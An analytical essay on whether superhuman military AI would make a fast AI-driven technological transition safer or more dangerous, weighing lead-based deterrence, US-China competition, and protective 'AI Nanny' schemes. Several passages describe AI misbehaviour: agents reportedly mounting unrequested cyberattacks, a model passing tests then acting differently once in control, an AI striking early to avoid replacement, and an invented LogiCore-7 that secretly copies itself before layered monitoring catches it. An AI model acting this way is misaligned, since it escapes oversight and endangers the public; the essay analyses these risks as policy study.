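# Whether superhuman military AI would help or harm the passage through a technological singularity

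## What superhuman military AI is, and what a good transition would be

Superhuman military AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human staffs and commanders at strategy, intelligence, weapons design, cyber operations and directing forces. No state has shown that it has such a system. If one is built, it will probably be during a technological singularity, a period when AI speeds up research so much that technology and society change faster than people can foresee or manage. Some analysts think it would make that period safer by keeping the peace, either because one power would be too strong to challenge or because rivals would understand each other better and could defend themselves against dangerous AI. Others expect it to provoke a war, escape human control, or give a few people power that nobody could take back.

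### From faster research to faster weapons

The usual explanation of how a singularity would start is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which developers use AI to do AI research, the research produces a better system, and that system does the next round of research faster. At some point the loop would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. It might then produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human or human organisation in nearly every field.

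The loop would matter much less to soldiers if it stayed inside computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that it would not, since AI that can replace human researchers can work on materials or engines as well as on software. They think that a century's worth of technological progress in ten years is more likely than not. Their argument starts from a model that economists use for research in general:

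growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, reflects that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort. When human research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at first and then grow by 40% a year. Together, the jump and a decade of that growth multiply research effort by roughly 620. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, or about ten million-fold over a decade.

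This seemingly enormous margin comes from a model that counts only thinking. Research also needs laboratories, prototypes and trials, some of which have to run one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, a round number that they assume rather than measure. In a footnote they also try a harsher model, in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for experiments. In that model, the same ten million-fold increase speeds technology up by only about thirteen times, even before the easy ideas run out, and they grant that the case is then no longer clear. This suggests that cyber operations and weapons that engineers can simulate well would advance first, while hardware that needs long physical testing would lag.

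AI could increase the number of weapons as well as improve their design. If robots built the factories that build robots, human labour would no longer limit industrial output, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think might then double every few years or even every few months. With many times more industrial capacity, a state could build many times more weapons. As a rough precedent, the power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the peak of the Cold War stockpiles in the 1980s.

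People would not speed up with these changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. AI advisers might make up for some of the lost time, but leaders would still have to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it.

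The main doubt about this picture is that the loop may not run away. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two claims that forecasters often join, that AI will surpass people at AI research and that it will soon afterwards surpass them at everything else. Sceptics argue that the second does not follow from the first, because other fields need data that nobody can collect inside a computing centre. Tadepalli finds this plausible but does not claim to have settled it. War between great powers is an especially hard case, since nobody has fought one with present weapons and an AI would have few records to learn from. An intelligence explosion in software might therefore produce AI that is excellent at programming but unproven at military command.

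### What counts as superhuman military AI

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger list five functions that an advanced military AI would probably combine, some of which already exist separately. It would plan strategy and directly control a country's defence units, including human soldiers. It would run the nuclear deterrent, both the early warning of an attack and the system that retaliates even after extensive damage. It would also design and manufacture new weapons, and conduct cyber operations, including attacks on an adversary's own AI.

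Turchin and Denkenberger think that a failure in any one of these could become a global catastrophe, without any runaway self-improvement. A planning system might advise its government to strike now or lose forever. A control system could pass one wrong order to every unit at once. False alarms have occurred in nuclear warning before, and people would find a mistake harder to recognise if an AI had made the assessment. Weapons research can succeed beyond its sponsors' intentions, as it did in the 1940s, when the nuclear programme led on to thermonuclear bombs. And the other side may treat a cyber operation as an act of war. (They argue separately that a self-improving AI would take on military goals whatever its makers wanted.)

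The list separates autonomous weapons from superhuman planning systems, which public debate runs together. An autonomous weapon, such as a drone that picks and attacks its own targets, belongs to the lowest layer of the system, and Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it may be the safest part. A country could own thousands of such drones and still leave every important decision to human generals. A superhuman planning system could also direct an army that had no autonomous weapons.

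A superhuman military AI must also do more than beat people at one task. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, plays far better than any human, but the rules of Go never change. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that commanders have often won wars by breaking what everyone took to be the rules. An AI general would therefore need a broader understanding than any game demands.

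Chinese military writers used the phrase "battlefield singularity" in the 2010s for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human command. It concerns the speed of fighting, whereas the technological singularity concerns the pace of research, and it does not require especially clever machines. Turchin and Denkenberger in effect compare it to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, to which high-speed automated trading contributed. Two military systems running quite ordinary software might likewise coexist without incident for months and then escalate against each other within minutes or less.

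### Advantage and deterrence

Much of the argument over superhuman military AI is about how large a lead it could give. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. A state would have one if, for example, its AI could disable every rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. A singleton is a single decision-maker at the highest level in the world that can prevent any challenge to itself. A world government with real power over every army would be a singleton, and so would a dictator or an AI that ruled the whole world unopposed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought both terms into the discussion of AI. A state with a decisive strategic advantage may not become a singleton, because it may decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not set out to rule the world, although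 historians can argue about whether it had the means.

The main obstacle to any such advantage over a nuclear power today is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. An attacker who destroyed every missile silo and airfield in the United States would still face the missiles on submarines hidden at sea. As long as both sides have this ability, neither can win by striking first, and a lead in AI would be decisive only if it let one side stop the other's retaliation.

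Attempts to become safe from that threat can create a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of missile defence. A government may want a shield only to survive, but a shield that worked would let it attack without fear of retaliation. A leading power that expected its rivals to build the same shield might feel pressure to start a preventive war, striking before they finished to stop them from becoming stronger. Such a war could break out even if every government wanted only to protect itself.

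### The test of a good transition

The transition is the years from the first AI that can replace leading researchers to a new stable distribution of power. It goes well if the great powers do not fight one another, people do not lose control of AI, and no lasting tyranny results. A transition could meet this low standard and still bring mass unemployment or small wars. But the three failures it rules out are the ones from which the world would be least likely to recover, and the ones military AI affects most directly.

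Control is the vaguest of the conditions. One usable marker is the "Point of No Return" in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how things turn out. People might pass it without a battle, for instance by handing over one function after another to misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at one in ten or higher. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the US Defense Department.

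The main concern about tyranny is that it could last. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that an automated army and police that obeyed one ruler would remove that check.

The conditions can conflict. Suppose one state builds superhuman military AI so far ahead of everyone else that no rival dares to resist. The great powers don't go to war, and the AI does exactly what its owners tell it. But whoever gives the orders now commands a force that will fire on a crowd whenever ordered to, at home or abroad, so the result may be peace under a permanent dictatorship. Spreading advanced AI among several countries, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend for data centres and the supply of chips, makes dictatorship less likely, but it also leaves several powers able to fight.

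### Where things stand in December 2026

Armed forces already use AI in war, but the clearest sign that a transition may be near comes from the AI companies, which now use general-purpose models for much of the work of improving their successors. The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are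 analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Forecasts still shortened quickly. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presented new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI may develop. Their main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. All the forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it even odds of coming before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Soon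 afterwards, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, told readers of the military magazine Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

Mowshowitz gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance but, if nobody slows down, would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Tadepalli is more doubtful. To explain the METR estimate by AI assistance alone, Tadepalli had earlier assumed that AI makes each Anthropic researcher about seven times faster. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, which is hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI compared its newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with having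 no AI, so the result is weaker evidence against the sevenfold figure than it seems. Tadepalli's stronger objection is that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments.

Recent AI progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, and expert forecasters of world events had underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

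It is therefore reasonable to plan for AI that can replace leading AI researchers within about two years. The evidence for AI that surpasses experts in every field by then is much weaker, because METR studied only AI research. Even AI that surpassed experts in every field would not immediately be superhuman military AI in the full sense. It could plan campaigns, design weapons and run cyber operations from a data centre, but a government would still have to connect it to armed forces and build what it designed, which might take some time. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the usual lead time for a new power station or high-tech factory at one to three years, not counting permit delays.

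## The case for help: one side's lead ends the contest

The case for letting one power get far ahead starts from the danger of a close race. If two countries reached superintelligence within weeks of each other, neither could safely stop to check whether its AI was under control, and each would fear what the other might do first. A country with a long lead could safely slow down, and its rivals would have less reason to gamble on a war they expected to lose. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the fullest version of this argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended a related strategy since 2024, though he now wants to use the lead differently.

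### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's first premise is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, like the one the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the technological gap between the two sides at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence squeezed a century of military research into a decade, a lead of two or three years would open a gap of the same size. He believes the leader could even disarm a nuclear rival, which is the most disputed step in the argument. The Gulf War doesn't support that step, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also spent years building its equipment and training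 with it.

Aschenbrenner then argued that somebody would get this power, so a country that abstained would only leave it to others. He thought a treaty would not hold because the gain from cheating would be too large. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which one small secret programme could overpower everyone who complied. He also expected China to compete in earnest once its leaders took AGI seriously. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total, and he thought it could steal whatever algorithms it lacked.

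If somebody must hold such power, Aschenbrenner wants it to be a democracy. He says he does not know what the right values are, so people should keep a system in which they can experiment and correct mistakes. A dictator with a robotic army and police could permanently end that system. His argument does not depend on Western values being correct.

The next premise is that a large lead gives developers time for safety work. During an intelligence explosion, they might need to stop for six months to make sure their systems are safe, or move much of their computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country two years ahead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin, and he expects that it would race on regardless.

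Finally, once the United States is clearly going to win, it offers China and other adversaries a deal. It will stay out of their internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accept safety rules and give up building rival systems. Aschenbrenner says that America handled nuclear weapons this way, and that no other path has ever worked.

The nuclear history fits Aschenbrenner's plan badly. The United States tried to negotiate from a nuclear monopoly, with the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he takes as his model, came only in 1968, after five states had tested nuclear weapons. The two superpowers drafted it together when each could already destroy the other.

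Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, place Aschenbrenner in a wider "dominance doctrine" and point out a further assumption, that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. They also observe that people who hope for a peaceful victory by democracies rarely predict one with confidence. Aschenbrenner calls a healthy democratic lead only "probably" the safest path.

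### Amodei's coalition, and how his position changed

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get ahead in powerful AI and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that democracies could turn their superiority into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

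Amodei's reasons overlapped with Aschenbrenner's. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said he still worried about racing, but that if the United States and China were evenly matched, nothing would stop either from pressing on. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, he argued that strict chip controls would determine whether the world was unipolar or bipolar. As late as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with 50 million minds more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and warned that a state which controlled it might dominate the world. But he advised governments to pass only limited rules until there was evidence for stronger ones.

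By September, Amodei had decided there was enough evidence to call for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives AI companies two reasons to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on alignment. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company, companies in democracies would then coordinate their pace, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

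Dario Amodei would have American AI companies slow down by no more than their lead over China. If they slow any further, he says in a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He argues that this would be a grave danger to the world because Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz replies that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers care less about alignment, and that after OpenAI's incidents it is hard to call American companies careful.

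Amodei has changed his view most on the purpose of the lead. In 2024 he wanted democracies to build on it until they had a lasting upper hand. Now he mainly wants time to make AI safe, and he would let American companies use up some of their lead to get it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) denies that his strategy ever meant rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he has kept much of the older view. In the same essay, he rejects a pause, insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and asks Washington to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls.

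### From lead to settlement

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei describes in detail how a lead would bring about peace. Suppose the United States and its allies are two years ahead of China and have begun to connect a superhuman military AI to their forces.

At first China can see that it is falling behind, but not how far. For this stage to stay peaceful, its leaders must believe that they can survive in second place and that waiting will leave them better off than attacking. Aschenbrenner concedes that they may not believe this. He expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, because a rival will have only a short time to disable the leader's data centres.

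The leader must then show that its advantage is real. It might shoot down a large salvo of its own test missiles in public, or brief Chinese officials privately on weaknesses in their networks. China has to believe the demonstration without mistaking it for the start of an attack, which becomes harder as the demonstration becomes more impressive. Revealing a weakness also lets China repair it, which would reduce the leader's advantage.

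The next step is the offer, which works only if Chinese leaders believe that refusing would leave them worse off and that the United States will keep its word when it is stronger still. The second condition raises a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. American advocates of a lead have made the promise harder to believe. Aschenbrenner would guarantee non-interference, but according to The Decoder, Amodei's January essay urged democracies to have their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The prospect of an "eternal 1991" is also unlikely to reassure Chinese leaders, since the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year.

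Under the settlement, China would give up or limit its most advanced AI and admit inspectors. It would have to believe that the inspectors were not choosing targets and that later American presidents would honour the deal. The United States would have to be confident that it could find a secret programme. Aschenbrenner's own objection to treaties also applies to his settlement, because a cheat could gain a great deal unless the leader stayed so far ahead that cheating was hopeless. The settlement therefore seems to need a permanent American lead.

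### How large the lead is

Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy lead is two years, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. In January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind put China only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Brookings puts the gap at "several months or more". The AI Futures Project says the gap stays small because companies learn from one another's published papers, query one another's models and hire one another's researchers, which keeps all the big developers in both countries within about a year of each other.

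Some of this copying is deliberate policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan that observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production and meanwhile use smuggled chips and stolen technology to stay one or two years behind, instead of four or five. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals are closing the gap by unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

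Theft could erase the lead. Aschenbrenner warned that China might steal a finished AI system that can do AI research, start its own intelligence explosion and run it with less caution. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another state can copy it overnight. Parrack also judges that the leading companies are not on track to prevent such theft.

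Parrack answers that the lead that matters is in computing power, which spies cannot steal. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because parallel research efforts partly duplicate each other, he estimates that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. If both companies started with equally good models, the American company could match its counterpart's pace with under a third of its chips and use the rest for safety and security.

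The advantage is even larger in running AI than in developing it. If China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI workers, including military ones, and China has 0.5. The United States can then run 17 times as many. The nine-to-one ratio is uncertain. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. But Miller (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, expected the United States and its partners to keep a dramatic lead for several years.

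This is a good reply to the charge that the lead is too short, but it doesn't fully address the danger of theft. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can train competitive models with far less total computing power by concentrating it on a few priority projects. China's shortage of computing power limits how many companies can compete at the frontier and how widely they can deploy their models. The American advantage is probably large and hard to steal if military strength comes from running millions of AI workers, but a stolen model might be enough if that strength comes from one breakthrough, such as a cyber weapon that a single system could design. Aschenbrenner relies on both kinds of strength and doesn't say which would come first.

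In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that this confusion is the central flaw in Amodei's claim about China. He asks which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles. Drones also need minerals, engineers and supply lines, which a better model does not provide by itself. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He would also worry if Chinese AI could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair. But the danger would then be that particular gap, which would be hard to judge from a country's place on a general ranking of models.

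Aschenbrenner could reply that these distinctions are temporary, because superintelligence would soon design the drones and run the factories too. But by his own account, China is better at building things than the United States, so a contest that depended on factories might favour the country with the second-best model. Bauschard's criticism therefore seriously weakens the claim that a lead in models is a lead in military power, although it does not rule out that a large enough lead in models would become one.

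Bauschard also objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of governments when he discusses China. The objection is only partly fair, since Amodei lists alignment failures among the dangers of a Chinese lead. It applies better to his military scenario, in which China uses obedient AI to dominate the democracies.

### Spending the lead on safety

How much a lead could improve safety depends on how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes that a year or two would bring large gains in safety. Lifland (2026) believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has over China (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, AI Futures Project). Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so neither estimate is based on experience.

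Lifland also estimates how much particular measures would delay AI progress. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. In Lifland's model, if the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those delays could use up much of a lead of several months, unless America's extra chips made up for them. The steps Anthropic has taken alone would have much smaller effects. It is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the policy lasted throughout the intelligence explosion. Anthropic also postponed a training run by six weeks, which Lifland's model estimates would cause a delay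 of two to three days.

Aschenbrenner's premises are in tension. He thinks that in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but then a leader who stopped for six months might lose to a rival five months behind. Faster AI progress makes a short lead more valuable in war and also more dangerous to give up. Aschenbrenner's answer is to build a longer lead beforehand, while Parrack's is to use spare chips instead of time. The United States would put, say, twice as much computing power as China into AI research, so that its lead still grew, and use the rest for safety and security. That is the most practical version of the idea, provided that alignment research can use extra chips as well as it could use extra years.

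It also requires someone able to make the choice. American companies hold the technology, and one that slowed down alone would lose first to its American competitors. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. But senior politicians have mostly talked about keeping the lead. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real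 conflict*).

A government could also use the lead to dominate other states. Amadori and colleagues point out that a decisive strategic advantage would let it stop every other AI programme by force or threat, which might look surer than a treaty. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this "terrible temptation" and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will keep the government from giving in to it. Amodei's coalition carries the same risk. A critic in Current Affairs attacks its division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects that the American leader in control had recently invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. Amodei's main safeguard is legal. The Decoder reports that he wants new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, against AI surveillance at home. These would protect Americans from their own government but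 would not protect the foreign states whose trust the plan needs.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejected the coalition strategy in 2024 on grounds of American self-interest, calling it "fundamentally flawed" whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If the leader cannot control what it builds, a longer lead only determines which country loses control first. Supporters of a lead can answer that they want it to provide time for safety work, but it provides that time only if the leader is willing to slow down.

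### Whether the rival would accept

Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay gives some evidence of how a rival would receive the offer. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering". The commerce ministry saw proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) highlighted his prediction that chip controls and related measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by wanting China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back.

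State media are a poor guide to what Chinese officials would accept in private. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official attacks dealt mostly with how Amodei talked about China and hardly addressed the idea of slowing down. They found Chinese technical and policy experts sceptical of his motives and of whether the plan could work, which is different from rejecting it outright. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them that concern about frontier risks was growing, and that there was interest in slowing down as one response. In his November essay Amodei also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the quarrel did not prevent all cooperation.

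Aschenbrenner could fairly say that none of this tests his plan, because he would make the offer only after China knew it had lost. A state in that position might well sign. But it would first have to see its defeat coming without using force, and then accept permanent second place. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will never accept permanent second place. They would have the United States negotiate from strength without anyone having to win first, by threatening to throttle China's AI progress to get a slowdown that binds both sides.

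In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety after securing its advantage in computing power. Lifland would instead have the United States pause its own AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and resume, as slowly as it safely could, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Anthropic's approach protects the United States better if the talks fail. But China would be negotiating while export controls widened the gap, and it would have little reason to sign unless Washington were willing to give up part of its advantage in the deal.

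## The case for help: defence against dangerous AI and steadier relations between states

A lead in AI keeps the peace only if the other countries accept being behind. AI might also make the transition safer without any country winning. It could protect everyone against dangerous technology, including other AI, or help rivals of roughly equal strength understand each other, check each other's arsenals and keep their promises.

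### A guardian to buy time

The most ambitious plan for protection is the "AI Nanny" of Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI. He described it in a magazine essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), and a journal article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012). The Nanny would delay the singularity until people understood how to bring one about safely. In the article, Goertzel also considers preventing it permanently.

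Goertzel starts from five premises: nobody can halt technological progress; as it continues, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill; people will become less able to monitor this and step in; a guardian of limited intelligence would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that people could trust to remake the world; and a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. Goertzel thinks the first four are likely but not certain, and he treats the last as a value judgement. He concludes that if all five hold, a temporary guardian is probably a good idea.

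The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which Goertzel considers a modest gap. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control factories, vehicles and a huge number of robots. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly raising its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would work to end disease and scarcity, prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and listen to people who thought it was misreading its instructions. Within 200 years it would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

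The Nanny would have to be a superhuman military AI, though Goertzel does not describe it as a weapon. To stop a government from building a forbidden system, it would need to be able to overpower that government's armed forces. The Nanny would be a singleton, even though no country would have won the race.

Goertzel sees two ways the Nanny could be installed. One party could do it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do today. The builders might also give themselves a secret override. Goertzel answers that other people would suspect this and might torture them for the password, which gives them a reason not to create one. This is a poor safeguard, since anyone who went after the builders once the Nanny was running would have to get past it. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is better, but governments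 would have to agree on it before one of them felt able to act alone.

Critics also doubt that the Nanny could be both safe and limited. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", an older name for superintelligence that reliably keeps goals good for people. Goertzel thinks the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, and the Nanny would not rewrite itself. He also sees no reason for it to become greedy, since power corrupts people because of human psychology. These are fair replies about how the Nanny's goals might change later, but its designers must still get the goals right at the start. Goertzel admits that he has no perfect solution and that the Nanny might misread even its instruction to listen to criticism.

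One of his assumptions is also outdated. He expected engineers to write explicit goals into advanced AI, and he conceded that limiting it might be harder if its designers understood little of its inner workings. Today's leading models are closer to the harder case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that training rewards an AI for its behaviour, but the reasons for that behaviour remain largely unknown, and many different goals can lead to it. A Nanny trained this way might pass every test and then behave differently once it controlled the world's robots.

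Even an AI with good goals might not stay peaceful. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that it would need weapons to protect everyone from other AIs, and that it might acquire them before it was intelligent enough to foresee the consequences of using them. If two countries each launched a well-meaning AI to protect people, the two AIs could go to war with each other.

The promise to step down is no more secure. Goertzel says that the figure of 200 years is somewhat arbitrary, and that people could launch the Nanny again if they still had no safe way forward. But the Nanny's instruction to step down conflicts with its instruction to prevent any technology that threatens its control, because an AI capable of replacing it would be such a technology. Researchers would need the Nanny's permission to develop its successor, and if it rejected every candidate, nobody could overrule it. Goertzel also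 imagines somebody finding a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it is too late to fix, and he offers no remedy.

Goertzel calls his own plan odious but necessary, like government, and asks critics for a realistic alternative that is less odious. *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes keeping the policing but without superhuman intelligence. Narrow AI, which handles only particular tasks, would run a worldwide surveillance system to stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. Goertzel's plan depends on solving alignment before launch, since a superhuman system would be more likely to outwit its owners. The owners of a narrow system could use it to impose permanent tyranny, so that plan depends on finding owners whom the rest of the world can trust.

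### More robots, less intelligence

Large robotic forces could also reduce how capable a protective AI needs to be. A government with few robots might need an extremely clever AI to stop a rogue system, while one with many thousands could use much simpler software to guard laboratories and power stations, search buildings and disconnect computers. It might then be able to defend itself earlier and have less reason to build the more powerful AI it was worried about.

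This is a weak argument for building robot armies, because the same machines would make a violent takeover easier. An AI that tried to seize power by force might only have to break into the robots' control system, instead of having to persuade, pay or threaten people to act for it. Large numbers of civilian robots would create a similar danger. The exchange makes sense only if governments can secure their robots more reliably than they could align a cleverer AI, and if rival governments secure theirs equally well.

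### Defence without a world policeman

Many separate defences might provide some of the Nanny's protection without giving anyone control of the world. The case for favouring defensive technology is that developers can choose what to work on first, so they could use AI to repair software, detect new diseases and speed up vaccines before attackers get equally capable AI. Defenders would also begin with most of the world's computers, factories and money, and AI would multiply both their resources and the attackers'.

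The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether defences of this kind could stop an AI capable of taking over the world. It considers an AI that spends years gaining influence before it strikes, and one that attacks during or soon after its development. An early attack might be easier to defeat because, as the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out, a model that expects its developers to replace it within months may have to act before it is sure of winning.

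The Observatory recommends several imperfect layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. In its worked example, an AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests and secretly installs copies of itself on other systems. Cybersecurity software and wider monitoring pick up the pattern, a second set of AI tools explains it to a crisis team, and people shut the system down in time. The example shows how the layers would fit together, but its outcome is invented, so it is not evidence that they would work.

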